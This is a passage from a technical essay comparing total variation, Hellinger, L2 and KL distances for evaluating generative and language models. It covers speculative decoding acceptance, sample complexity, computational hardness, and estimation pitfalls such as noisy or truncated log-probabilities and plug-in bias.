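TV also determines how often an outcome from p can match one from q. A *coupling* produces pairs of outcomes, X and Y, which may depend on each other in any way as long as X alone follows p and Y alone follows q. For any event E, P(E) − Q(E) is at most the probability that X falls in E and Y does not, which is at most the probability that X and Y differ. They therefore differ with probability at least TV, and the best coupling achieves exactly that. With a TV of 0.03, the best coupling matches the model's outcome to the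 reference's 97 per cent of the time.

Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up language models, uses such a coupling. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and a large target model checks them in parallel, which takes less time than generating them one by one. Here p is the target's distribution for the next token and q is the draft's. The procedure accepts a proposed token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and replaces the rejected token with one drawn with probability proportional to max(p(x) − q(x), 0).

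The probability that the draft model proposes x and the procedure accepts it is q(x)·min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x)). Summing over all tokens gives an acceptance rate of 1 − TV, a formula that *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) credits to Leviathan and colleagues (2023). With probability TV, the procedure rejects the proposal and draws a replacement, which supplies the missing p(x) − q(x) for each token that the draft model under-produces. The final token therefore follows p exactly for any draft model, as *Not-a-Bandit* (2025) notes. If the loaded die is the draft model and the fair die is the target, the procedure keeps every one to five, keeps a third of the sixes, and replaces the other sixes with an even draw from one to five. It keeps two thirds of the drafts overall, and the final rolls are fair. By the coupling argument, no other checking method can accept more often for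 a single token, as *Trees from Marginals* (2026) observes.

Measurements agree closely with the formula. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (2026) computed acceptance from both models' probabilities over about 39 million checked drafts for the open language model Qwen3-8B, and came within 0.0009 of the observed rate in every run. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) measured TV on existing text and used it to predict acceptance on newly generated text, with average errors of 1.3 and 1.0 per cent. Predictions from KL needed separate calibration for each kind of text. Neither TV nor KL reliably identified the fastest draft model, because speed also depends on how long each draft model takes to run. The formula holds only when the models sample. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, the target accepts a token only if it is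 the target's own first choice (*When Is a Draft Accepted?*, 2026).

The choice of distance affects which draft model ranks best, and ranking by KL can favour a slower one. Sharma (2026), in *TVP*, fine-tuned the same draft model for Qwen3-8B with different training objectives. The version trained on TV yielded 4.42 tokens per check by the target, and the version trained on KL yielded 4.14. The KL-trained draft had the lowest KL at every level of uncertainty in the target's next token, but the target accepted its tokens 7 per cent less often at the 86 per cent of positions where the next token was fairly predictable.

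TV is a poor training objective for a model that starts from random weights, though. Its gradient weights each under-produced token by the draft model's probability for it, which is close to zero at the start, whereas KL's gradient uses the target's probability. When trained from scratch, the draft model reached 4.47 tokens with TV, 4.59 with a mixture of 90 per cent TV and 10 per cent KL, and 4.65 with a schedule that moves gradually from a KL-like objective to TV. So the best distance for ranking finished models is not necessarily the best one for training.

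Because the target model stops at the first rejected token, *REAL Loss* (2026) treats the number of tokens accepted in a row as a better proxy for speed than the acceptance probability of a single token. If each of seven drafted tokens is accepted independently, the expected run is 4.7 tokens at an acceptance probability of 0.9 and 3.2 tokens at 0.8. Raising TV from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore reduces the expected number of accepted tokens by about a third.

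### Repeated draws

Most users see more than one output. A buyer of synthetic records receives thousands, and small errors can add up to an obvious difference. TV for one draw does not determine TV for a batch, but Hellinger distance does determine Hellinger distance for a batch. The probability of a batch of independent draws is the product of the probabilities of its outcomes. The sum of √(p·q) over all possible batches of m draws therefore factors into m copies of the one-draw sum, which is 1 − H². For a batch,

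H² of m draws = 1 − (1 − H²)^m

*The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints* (2025) states this for a general family of Hellinger affinities that includes Σ√(pq) as the symmetric member. The inequalities H² ≤ TV ≤ √2·H then apply to the batch. When m is much smaller than 1/H², the batch's H² is about m·H², so its TV is small and no test does much better than guessing. When m is several times 1/H², the batch's H² and TV are both close to 1.

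| Model | Best accuracy on one draw | 1/H² | Draws until the batch TV is ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51.5% | about 1,110 | 253 |
| B | 53% | about 270 | 63 |
| C | 51% | about 100 | 35 |

A batch TV of ½ lets a judge name the source correctly three times in four. For Model C, the number of draws needed to reach ½ can be calculated exactly. A judge can rule out C as soon as one of its 40 missing outcomes turns up, and a batch of m draws from the reference contains at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.98^m, which passes ½ at 35 draws. For A and B, no single outcome is decisive, so the judge has to combine many slight differences in probability. The log-likelihood ratio is then nearly normal, and the batch TV is about 2Φ(½√(m·χ²)) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and χ² = Σ (p(x) − q(x))²/p(x). χ² is 0.0072 for A and 0.0288 for B.

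B is the easiest model to detect with one draw, but C is easier from about 15 draws on. The number of draws needed to detect a model follows the Hellinger ranking. A is farthest from the reference in L2, although it is by far the hardest to detect.

Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, describe the general rule that Hellinger distance determines, up to constant factors, how many draws are needed to tell two known distributions apart. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives this number as roughly 1/H² for an error rate below one in ten. The constants differ between models. A and B reach a batch TV of ½ after 0.23/H² draws, and C after 0.35/H². According to *Tight Information Complexity of the Coin Problem in the Broadcast Model* (2026), other factors besides Hellinger distance matter for tests that are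 only slightly better than guessing. For instance, a test needs four draws from C to reach the 53 per cent accuracy it can reach with one draw from B.

TV alone gives only a wide range for the number of draws needed to detect a difference. That number scales as 1/H², and since H² lies between TV²/2 and TV, 1/H² lies between 1/TV and 2/TV². A coin whose bias is off by ε is near the upper end of this range. The lecture notes by Daskalakis and colleagues use Hellinger distance to prove that about 1/ε² tosses are necessary to tell it from a fair one. A coin that lands on its edge with probability ε is at the lower end and can be detected after about 1/ε tosses. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) cites a result that a number of independent texts proportional to 1/TV² is enough for reliable detection, even in the worst case. For Model C, 1/TV² is 2,500.

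Hellinger distance has the same advantage for distributions over many variables. Daskalakis and colleagues, in their study of which distances can be tested with few samples, describe work on Bayesian networks, which are models built from small groups of dependent variables. If two networks on v variables have a TV of ε, some small group of variables must differ by at least about ε/v in TV, or by at least about ε²/(2v) in squared Hellinger distance. The number of samples needed to search for the TV gap grows faster than v, while the number needed for the Hellinger gap is roughly proportional to v.

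### Token sequences

A text is also a batch of draws, one per token. Two models can each have a per-token TV of 0.001 and still be very different over a text of 1,000 independent tokens.

- The reference tosses a fair coin for each token, and the model's coin lands heads with probability 0.501. The per-token H² is 0.0000005 and the sequence's H² is about 0.0005. The sequence TV is therefore at most 0.032, and its actual value is about 0.025.
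- The model produces, with probability 0.001 at each position, a token that should never occur. The per-token H² is 0.0005, a thousand times larger, and the sequence contains at least one such token with probability 1 − 0.999^1000. The sequence TV is 0.63.

An evaluator who averages TV over tokens would call these models equally good. The average per-token H² separates them.

In real text each token depends on the ones before it, so exact multiplication no longer holds. KL still has an exact rule: the KL of the whole sequence equals the sum of the expected per-token KLs. Price and colleagues give this as the main reason practitioners use KL, and stress that TV has no such rule. In one of their constructions, two models emit the same filler token until a special token appears, which happens with probability 1/m at each of m positions. Each model draws the special token from its own distribution.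 If the two distributions do not overlap, the per-token TV before the special token is 1/m, but the sequence TV is about 0.63 for large m. Hellinger distance has an approximate rule. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, quote a bound showing that the squared Hellinger distance between whole sequences is at most seven times the sum of the expected per-token squared distances, with the preceding text drawn from the reference.

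Recent theory of how language models learn uses Hellinger distance between whole sequences. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, consider a learner that picks, from M candidate models, the one that gives N training sequences the highest probability. If the true distribution is among the candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

H² ≤ log(M/δ)/N

Their formula has an extra factor of 2 because they leave the ½ out of H², and it does not include the sequence length. They use Hellinger distance instead of KL because the log loss can be arbitrarily large on a single sequence, which makes KL hard to bound. The Hellinger bound holds even when the log loss is unbounded.

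*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses this to bound the loss in quality. If whole texts are scored between 0 and 1, the model's average score is at most √2·H below that of the true distribution. This follows from the TV bound on scores and TV ≤ √2·H. With a million candidates, 10,000 training sequences and δ = 0.01, H is at most 0.043, so the gap in average score is at most 0.061.

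When the reference always makes the same choice in the same situation, Foster and colleagues show that the loss is proportional to H² instead of H, and H² is much smaller when H is small. The reason is easiest to see when p puts all its probability on one text and q gives that text probability 1 − ε. Then TV is ε and H² is at least ε/2, as with missing outcomes, so TV is at most 2H².

These guarantees weaken when none of the candidates is right. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, worked through here for texts of 1,000 binary tokens. A common context occurs 999 times out of 1,000, and its tokens are fair coin tosses. In the rare context, every token is a 1. The candidate models have a single parameter between 0 and 1. At 0, the model's tokens are fair coin tosses in both contexts. At 1, the model produces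 a 1 with probability 0.508 in the common context and 0.731 in the rare one.

| Parameter | KL | H | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Training on likelihood minimises KL and chooses the parameter 1, which is about 200 times worse in TV. This happens because a very improbable text in a rare context adds so much log loss that reducing it makes the fit worse in the common context. Jiang and colleagues show that, for a class of simple models like this one, a fast algorithm can achieve a squared Hellinger distance at most roughly the square root of the text length times the best available. They also prove that no fast algorithm restricted to the same class can do better in general, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised solution.

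Xu and colleagues take the opposite view of which measure to use. They prove that likelihood training comes within a constant factor of the best candidate under KL at any length, and they call the growth under Hellinger distance an artifact of the metric. However, the error from limited data grows in proportion to length under KL, while under Hellinger distance it does not if the model reuses its parameters at every position. Their argument is a good reason to use KL for predicting or compressing existing text. For someone who will read or sell the generated text, the model with parameter 0 in the table is clearly better, although it ranks second under KL.

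### Rare events

Hellinger distance gives a bound on events that is often sharper than TV's for rare ones. Take any event E. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of √(p(x)·q(x)) over the outcomes in E is at most √(P(E)·Q(E)). Adding up the squared differences of roots within E therefore gives

Σ (√p(x) − √q(x))² = P(E) + Q(E) − 2 Σ √(p(x)·q(x)) ≥ (√P(E) − √Q(E))²

The sum on the left is part of the sum that equals 2H², so

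|√P(E) − √Q(E)| ≤ √2·H

More generally, discarding detail cannot increase Hellinger distance. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) uses this fact to bound the distance between distributions of the final bit by the distance between distributions of whole sequences.

Suppose E has probability 0.001 under the reference. For Model A, the TV bound limits the model's probability of E to 0.031, while the Hellinger bound limits it to (√0.001 + √2·0.030)², or 0.0055. For Model C, the TV bound is tighter, at 0.021 against 0.030. When E is very rare, the Hellinger bound is tighter if 2H² is smaller than TV, which it is for models with small relative errors.

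Neither bound helps much with very rare failures. If P(E) is one in a million and H is 0.05, √Q(E) can be as high as 0.001 + 0.0707, so Q(E) can be 0.005, which is 5,000 times the reference rate. A model can reach this rate by moving that much probability onto E, and its TV would be only about 0.005. To guarantee that the failure rate is at most two in a million, an evaluator would need H below 0.0003 or TV below 0.000001.

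The largest ratio q(x)/p(x) gives a useful guarantee even for rare events. If no ratio exceeds r, then Q(E) is at most r·P(E) for every event E. The largest ratio is 1.12 for Model A, 1.24 for B and 1.02 for C, so C has the strongest guarantee that no rare failure becomes much more common, even though it is farthest from the reference in Hellinger distance. But C gives zero probability to some events that are possible under the reference, which matters if the user needs those rare outcomes.

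### What L2 guarantees

A small L2 limits errors on events that contain few outcomes. If E contains k of the n outcomes, then

|P(E) − Q(E)| ≤ √(k(1 − k/n))·L2

This bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the fact that the differences p(x) − q(x) sum to zero. Model B has an L2 of 0.0038, so its probability for any single outcome is off by at most 0.0038. For the event made up of the 500 outcomes that B over-produces, the bound is 0.060, which is also the actual error. A small L2 therefore guarantees small errors on individual outcomes, but not on large groups of rare ones.

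L2 is enough when there are few outcomes. With four answer letters, the inequalities given earlier put TV between L2/√2 and L2, so the two distances will rank models much the same way on how evenly they spread the correct answer over the letters.

L2 also has a direct meaning in terms of coincidences. Expanding the square gives

L2² = Σ p(x)² + Σ q(x)² − 2 Σ p(x)·q(x)

The first two sums are *collision probabilities*, the chances that two independent draws from the reference, or two from the model, give the same outcome. The third is the chance that a draw from the reference matches an independent draw from the model. For the loaded die, the squared L2 distance is 0.167 + 0.300 − 0.333 = 0.133, as before. By the triangle inequality, the square roots of the two collision probabilities differ by at most the L2 distance.

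This makes L2 the right distance for some purposes, such as when the models generate user names and what matters is how often two users get the same one. The collision probability of the running reference is 0.0253, and Model B's L2 distance guarantees that Model B's collision probability is between 0.0241 and 0.0265. Its TV of 0.060 guarantees only that the probability of any event about a pair of draws, including a collision, changes by at most 0.116, which is useless here because that is more than four times the reference's collision probability.

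L2 distance also has an established use in the quadratic score, which penalises a forecast q by Σ q(y)² − 2q(x) when outcome x occurs. The expected penalty under the reference p is L2² − Σ p(y)², so the model with the lowest expected penalty also has the lowest L2. Ranking by L2 is therefore appropriate when losses are quadratic in the errors.

L2 is popular partly because testing it takes few samples. Daskalakis and colleagues show that checking whether L2 exceeds ε takes about 1/ε² samples, regardless of the number of outcomes n. But to guarantee that TV is below ε, L2 has to be below about ε/√n, and testing at that threshold removes the saving in samples.

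## Computing the distances when probabilities can be read off

An evaluator with probability access to both the reference and the model can compute all three distances directly from their definitions if the outcome space is small. In the running example, each distance takes one pass over 1,010 pairs of probabilities, and the result has no sampling error.

There are too many 500-token texts to list, but anyone who runs the model can compute the probability of any one of them. In a space that large, the evaluator can estimate a distance by drawing outcomes from the model and averaging a function of p(x) and q(x).

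### Averaging over the model's own outputs

With E_q standing for the average over outcomes drawn from the model,

TV = E_q[ max(0, 1 − p(x)/q(x)) ]

H² = 1 − E_q[ √(p(x)/q(x)) ]

The TV formula follows from writing the average as a sum over outcomes weighted by q(x). The weight cancels the division, since q(x)·max(0, 1 − p(x)/q(x)) = max(0, q(x) − p(x)). These terms add up to the model's total excess over p, which is TV. Similarly, q(x)·√(p(x)/q(x)) = √(p(x)·q(x)), and these terms add up to 1 − H².

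Outcomes with q(x) = 0 never cause a division by zero because, as Canonne and Rubinfeld point out, they are never drawn. They also add nothing to either sum, since max(0, 0 − p(x)) and √(p(x)·0) are both zero. The results still reflect missing outcomes, because the lost probability makes other outcomes too likely. For example, Model C never produces 40 rare outcomes, and p(x)/q(x) is 0.98 on everything it does produce, so a single draw gives the exact answers, TV = 0.02 and H² = 1 − √0.98 = 0.01005.

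Each draw contributes a number between 0 and 1 to the TV average. A number in that range is at least as large as its square, so the variance of each contribution is at most TV·(1 − TV). If 10,000 draws give an average of 0.04, the standard error is at most √(0.04 × 0.96 / 10,000) = 0.00196, and a 95 per cent interval extends at most from about 0.036 to 0.044. The model that gives invalid replies 4 per cent of the time reaches this limit, because every draw contributes either 0 or 1. Model A has many moderate errors instead of a few total ones, so its standard error with 10,000 draws is only 0.0005.

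The limit does not depend on n, the size of the outcome space, so 10,000 draws give the same limit for a die as for the set of all 500-token texts. Price and colleagues set the number of draws in advance at log(2/δ)/(2ε²), which guarantees an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ. An error of at most 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence takes 18,445 draws. Canonne and Rubinfeld prove that, in the worst case, no method that uses draws and probability lookups can improve on the 1/ε² by more than a constant factor.

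The distances are symmetric, so p and q can trade places in both formulas. An evaluator with many candidate models can then draw one sample from the reference and score it under every model. Using the same outcomes for all the models cancels some of the sampling noise in the comparisons.

Hellinger distance needs more care when the models are good. The average of p(x)/q(x) is the reference probability of everything the model can produce, which is at most 1. The variance of √(p(x)/q(x)) is therefore at most 1 − (1 − H²)², or about 2H². This limit doesn't depend on n either, but for Model A it allows a standard error of 0.0004 after 10,000 draws, when H² itself is only 0.0009. Taking each draw from the reference or the model with equal probability solves the problem. Each outcome then comes up with probability (p(x) + q(x))/2, so the average of

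(√p(x) − √q(x))² / (p(x) + q(x))

is exactly H². These terms also lie between 0 and 1, and for Model A they are all tiny, which cuts the standard error to 0.00001. For Model C the draws from the model alone are better, since their standard error is zero.

### Why the L2 formula fails on long outputs

The earlier expansion of L2² leads to a similar formula:

L2² = E_q[ q(x) − 2p(x) ] + Σ p(x)²

The last term is the same for every model, so a ranking can ignore it. But the average is much harder to estimate than the other two, because it is a small difference between larger numbers. In the running example, 10,000 draws leave a standard error of about 0.00025, while Model B's L2² is 0.000014. Exact summation is easy there and avoids this error.

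The formula fails for long sequences. If a reference produces 500 independent tokens, each 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, its sum of squared probabilities is (0.8² + 0.2²)^500, or about 10⁻⁸⁴, while a typical draw has probability 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Most of the sum comes from unusually probable strings with about 470 ones, and only about one draw in 10¹⁸ has that many. An estimate of the sum from 10,000 draws would typically be about a billion times too small.

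Even the exact L2 distance would rank models badly. A model that produces a 1 with probability 0.2 instead of 0.8 has a TV of almost 1 from this reference and an L2 of about 10⁻⁴². A model that matches the reference except for giving one fixed reply one time in a thousand has a TV of 0.001 and an L2 of 0.001. L2 therefore ranks the far worse model first, by 39 orders of magnitude.

### Exact computation when the outcome has independent parts

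Some large spaces allow exact answers. In a *product distribution* each position of a sequence has its own probabilities and the positions are independent. The earlier Hellinger rule for a batch of draws extends to this case, with one factor per position:

1 − H² = Π_i Σ_a √( p_i(a)·q_i(a) )

Here p_i(a) and q_i(a) are the probabilities of symbol a at position i. *A Continuous Relaxation for Discrete Bayesian Optimization* (2024) proves that the sum splits this way, and *Some notes on the Hellinger distance and various Fisher-Rao distances* traces the idea to Kakutani in 1948. With 100 positions and 20 symbols, the calculation takes 2,000 square roots instead of 20¹⁰⁰. The three sums in L2² split in the same way, so L2 is also easy to compute here, though it means little.

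TV does not split into separate calculations for each position, because whether p(x) exceeds q(x) depends on the whole sequence. *Total Variation Distance for Product Distributions is #P-Complete* (Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues, 2024) proves that computing it exactly is as hard as any problem in #P, the class of problems about counting the solutions to a puzzle. The proof shows how to use exact TV values to count how many subsets of a list of integers have the product T. For each integer a, the proof uses a coin that lands heads with probability a/(1 + a). A sequence of tosses then has a particular probability v exactly when the integers whose coins landed heads multiply to T.

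The remaining step is to count the sequences with probability exactly v. When v is small enough, one can build a second distribution whose TV distance from P is the sum of max(0, P(x) − v) over all sequences. One then adds a coin to both distributions, biased slightly towards heads in one and towards tails in the other. If the bias β is tiny, the contributions of sequences with P(x) ≠ v do not change, but each sequence with P(x) = v adds 2βv to the TV. The count is the increase in TV divided by 2βv.

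Cortes, Mohri and Rastogi find much the same division for finite-state machines that emit strings at random (*On the Computation of Some Standard Distances between Probabilistic Automata*). Computing L2 distance takes polynomial time, as does computing Hellinger distance if each string has only one path through the machine. Computing the sum of absolute differences is NP-hard, even for machines without loops. Squared differences are easier to sum because, unlike absolute differences, they expand into products that a larger machine can compute.

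Even when TV is hard to compute exactly, the sampling formula gives a good approximation. It needs very many draws only when TV is very small and the evaluator wants a small relative error. Estimating a TV of 0.000001 to within 10 per cent, for example, could take 100 million draws. *A simple polynomial-time approximation algorithm for the total variation distance* (2022) gave the first efficient method for product distributions that avoids this problem.

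*Linear time approximation of the TV distance between product distributions* (Anand, Benford and Guo, 2026) presents a faster algorithm, which ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found from a single prompt. The algorithm tosses a fair coin to choose p or q, draws a sequence from the chosen distribution, and reveals it one position at a time. An observer who doesn't see the coin keeps updating the probability that it chose p. Before each position, the algorithm computes exactly how much the gap between the observer's probabilities for p and q will grow on average, and it adds up these expected gains. The total has mean TV and a standard deviation of at most TV, so 10,000 runs give an error of at most 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, whether TV is 0.1 or 10⁻³⁰. The bound on the standard deviation relies on independent positions, so it may fail for language models, where a rare opening could lead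 to continuations that differ far more than the two models do overall.

*Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for TV up to a constant factor. At each position, a symbol is drawn from the average of the two distributions, and U = (p − q)/(p + q), where p and q are the symbol's probabilities under each. Up to the constant, TV is the smaller of 1 and the expected value of √(ΣU²). For 500 tosses of a fair coin against a coin with bias 0.51, the formula gives 0.22, and the true TV is about 0.18. Hellinger distance alone only places TV between 0.025 and 0.22. Because the constant is not specified, the formula cannot rank two models whose distances are close.

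### Mixtures and domain reduction

To sample from a mixture of product distributions, one picks one of several sets of per-position probabilities at random and fills in every position from that set. The hidden choice makes the positions dependent on each other. Feng, Fu and colleagues (2026) approximate TV between two such mixtures in *On Computing Total Variation Distance Between Mixtures of Product Distributions*, but their algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of sets. *On Deterministically Computing Total Variation Distance via Zonotope Compression* (2026) gives an algorithm that uses no randomness and also works for mixtures of Markov chains, where each symbol depends on the one before it.

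Bhattacharyya, Cormode and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation through Domain Reduction*, remove the exponential growth. They build sequences one position at a time and store, for each partial sequence, its probability under each of the k sets in the two mixtures. Any continuation multiplies these k numbers by k others, and p(x) − q(x) is a weighted sum of the results. The algorithm therefore needs only a smaller collection of partial sequences that nearly preserves the total absolute value of every possible weighted sum. A sampling step after each position finds such a collection and gives each remaining sequence a weight. The errors multiply from one position to the next, so longer sequences require a smaller error per step.

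The result is a relative approximation of TV in time polynomial in the length, the number of symbols and k, with a proof that the team formalised in Lean, a proof checker. Its practical value is less clear, because for 100 positions, ten sets and a 10 per cent error, the formula for the size of the collection gives more than a billion partial sequences, before an unspecified constant. The method extends to some probabilistic circuits, if the two circuits split the positions into groups in the same way. It doesn't extend to neural language models, whose next-token probabilities depend on the entire preceding text and have no short explicit description. *On Approximating Total Variation Distance* (2022) proves that even a relative approximation is NP-hard for sparse Bayesian networks, which limits what any such method can do.

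Estimating TV to within an absolute error is usually enough for ranking, since few evaluators need to know which of two models with TVs below 0.001 is better. The sampling formula works for any model whose probabilities can be looked up.

### Language models

Price and colleagues apply that formula to language models. They assume that the evaluator can get each model's next-token probabilities after any text. The evaluator adds up the log-probabilities of a sequence's tokens under each model, then subtracts one total from the other before exponentiating, because the probability of a long text can be too small for a computer's usual number format. For sequences of L tokens, the number of queries grows in proportion to L/ε², and Price and colleagues prove that no method can use fundamentally fewer. Generating 18,445 texts of 500 tokens and scoring each under both models takes about 28 million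 queries. The estimate has an absolute error and applies to one prompt and one length.

In practice, the probabilities are often noisy. The same model can return slightly different values for the same text, depending on which other requests the server processes with it. In one configuration, Price and colleagues measured a relative noise of 1.9 per cent per token. If the errors are independent, they grow to about 42 per cent over 500 tokens. This noise inflates TV, so even a model compared with itself appears to have a nonzero distance. Averaging 16 repeated queries at each position would reduce the 42 per cent to about 11. To save queries, Price and colleagues score many texts with few repeats, then correct the result using a few texts scored with many repeats. On 2,000-token texts, this took up to 1.3 times fewer queries than the best fixed number of repeats. Their method also works for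 evaluators who can only draw tokens, but it then needs many more queries.

One test compared vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running language models, using the same weights of Qwen3-0.6B. At 500 tokens, the total variation distance between their output distributions was 0.586 for a prompt asking for a story and 0.37 for a coding task. Because the same model can produce very different distributions on different software, an evaluator who ranks models by their distributions over whole texts should first measure this gap.

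### Faults in the probabilities

Both formulas assume that q(x) is the probability with which the model produced x. Price and colleagues found that the programs' built-in function for scoring a complete text does not always return this probability. In SGLang, it gave probability zero to 37 per cent of the texts the program had just generated. They avoided the problem by replaying each text through the normal generation process, forcing the program to choose the recorded token at every step, and saving the probabilities it computed.

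Truncated log-probabilities cause larger errors. Suppose the model is perfect, but the reference comes from a service with the usual cap of 20 log-probabilities, and the 20 listed tokens hold 99 per cent of the probability at each step. About 99.3 per cent of 500-token texts then contain at least one unlisted token. An evaluator who sets the missing probabilities to zero gets a TV of 0.99 for a perfect model. It is safer to compute a range, since an unlisted token's probability is at least zero and at most the smaller of the last listed token's probability and the total left over.

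Sometimes truncation is part of the model. If users receive text sampled from the 20 most probable tokens, that truncated distribution is q, and its distance from p is what matters. The setting can change the result a great deal, as the comparison of vLLM and SGLang shows:

| Tokens kept at each step | TV at 500 tokens | Part from texts impossible under one program | Part from differing probabilities |
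|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.39 |

The estimated TV can be wrong without any warning if the samples and the probabilities come from different temperatures. Suppose p gives heads probability 0.6, and so does the model at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, the model gives heads probability 0.69, so its TV from p is 0.09. If the evaluator samples at temperature 0.5 but reads off probabilities for temperature 1, the ratio p(x)/q(x) is 1 on every draw and the estimated TV is zero.

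Finally, the reference may be unnormalised, meaning that its values do not add up to 1, because a formula gives only relative weights. If the weights add up to 1.05, the TV estimate is off by at most 0.05, but H² for a perfect model comes out as 1 − √1.05, which is negative. For a small space, the evaluator can add up the weights and divide each one by the total. For some structured models, such as the tree-shaped ones that Bhattacharyya, Cormode and colleagues treat, the evaluator can compute the total exactly by combining the parts step by step.

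Estimating the total from the model's own draws, as the average of weight divided by q(x), leaves out every outcome the model never produces. For Model C this average is 0.98 even when the weights are already correct, and dividing by it turns every ratio into exactly 1. The estimated TV and Hellinger distance are then both zero, even though Model C never produces 40 of the outcomes it should.

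## Estimating the distances from samples

Often the evaluator knows p exactly but can only sample from the model. The *plug-in estimate* replaces q(x) in the distance formula with the frequency of x among N samples. For a die and a few thousand rolls, it is accurate to about 0.01. With a thousand or more possible outcomes, it can be far too high, and because the excess differs between models, it can also rank them in the wrong order.

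### The noise floor

A finite sample from a perfect model does not match p exactly. For 100 rolls of a fair die, the plug-in TV between the observed frequencies and the fair distribution averages about 0.09. The average distance for a perfect model at sample size N is called the *noise floor*.

The floor comes from random variation in the sampled frequencies. The frequency of outcome x has variance p(x)(1 − p(x))/N, so the average squared L2 of a perfect model is (1 − Σp(x)²)/N. The L2 floor is therefore at most 1/√N, however many outcomes there are. The frequency of x differs from p(x) by about 0.8·√(p(x)/N) on average, and the TV floor is half the sum of these differences over all outcomes. The average H² is about (n − 1)/(8N) when each outcome is expected to appear many times. The floors for TV and H therefore grow with the number of outcomes n, roughly as √(n/N).

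| Draws | TV floor | H floor | L2 floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.031 |
| 10,000 | 0.096 | 0.121 | 0.0099 |
| 100,000 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.0031 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0098 | 0.011 | 0.0010 |

These are the floors for the running reference, with its ten common and 1,000 rare outcomes. With 10,000 draws, the TV floor is higher than the true TV of all three models (0.030 for Model A, 0.060 for Model B and 0.020 for Model C). Nine tenths of that floor comes from the rare outcomes, because each is expected to appear five times and its count differs from five by 1.75 on average. Even with a million draws, far more than an evaluator with probability access needs, the TV floor is half of Model C's TV.

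For a quick estimate, *Distributed clustering in partially overlapping feature spaces* (2025) quotes an upper bound of ½√(n/N) on the average TV between the sample frequencies and the true distribution. For the running reference with 10,000 draws, the bound is 0.159 and the actual average is 0.096. The gap is partly due to the unevenness of the reference. For a uniform reference, the average would be about 0.13. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (van der Hoeven and Olkhovskaia, 2025) gives the best possible squared error at error probability δ as proportional to (n + ln(1/δ))/N, for both TV and Hellinger distance. For n = 1,010 and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3, which is small compared with n, so an unlucky sample is not much worse than an average one.

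*Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) notes that about n/ε² draws from a distribution on n outcomes bring the observed frequencies within a TV of ε of the true probabilities, but that no sample size works for every distribution on infinitely many outcomes. An evaluator who treats each distinct text as an outcome is close to the infinite case.

KL divergence from the reference to the observed frequencies fails sooner than TV or H. In 10,000 draws from a perfect model, an average of about seven of the rare outcomes never appear, which makes the KL infinite in more than 99 samples out of 100.

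### Bias that depends on the model

Sampling noise raises the plug-in TV by different amounts for different models, so it can change their ranking. The table gives the average plug-in TV for the three models.

| Draws | Perfect model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.096 | 0.118 | 0.109 | 0.105 |
| 100,000 | 0.031 | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.043 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.061 | 0.025 |
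| Exact | 0 | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.020 |

With 10,000 draws, B scores better than A in roughly 19 samples out of 20, although B's true TV is twice as large. This happens because errors smaller than the sampling noise have little effect on the score. Model A's errors shift the expected count of a common outcome by 60, where the scatter is about 22, while Model B's shift the expected count of a rare outcome by 1.2, where the scatter is about 2.2. An error δ that is small compared with the scatter s raises the average absolute gap by only about 0.4·δ²/s, instead of by δ.

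Subtracting the floor does not help. It leaves 0.021 for A, 0.013 for B and 0.008 for C, which is still the wrong order.

Subtracting the perfect model's average works much better for Hellinger distance than for TV. With 10,000 draws, the average plug-in H² is 0.0146 for a perfect model, 0.0155 for A, 0.0191 for B and 0.0238 for C. Subtracting 0.0146 and taking the root gives H of 0.030, 0.067 and 0.096, close to the true 0.030, 0.061 and 0.100. H² is smooth at q = p, whereas TV has a kink there, so noise adds nearly the same amount to H² for a perfect model as for a slightly wrong one. But the standard error of a single H² estimate is about 0.0008, so one sample of this size cannot distinguish A from a perfect model.

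*Proper Losses for Discrete Generative Models* (Frongillo, Kimpara and Waggoner, 2022) shows that plug-in L2 is also biased, and favors models that are less random than the reference. The average plug-in L2² equals the true L2² plus the total variance of the sample frequencies, so a model can lower its average score by reducing that variance, even if it moves away from p. In the paper's example, the reference coin lands heads with probability 0.1. With ten tosses, a correct coin has an average plug-in L2² of 0.018, while the best-scoring coin lands heads with probability 0.056 and averages 0.014. With five tosses or fewer, the best-scoring coin never lands heads.

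With N draws, the best-scoring model exaggerates every deviation of p from the uniform distribution over the n outcomes by a factor of N/(N − 1). At 10,000 draws the exaggeration is one part in 10,000, so it matters only for small samples. But small samples are common in evaluations that use many prompts and draw a few replies to each. Averaging over prompts reduces the scatter of the final score but not its bias. For example, a perfect model still gets a mean TV of 0.09 over a thousand prompts about fair dice with 100 rolls each.

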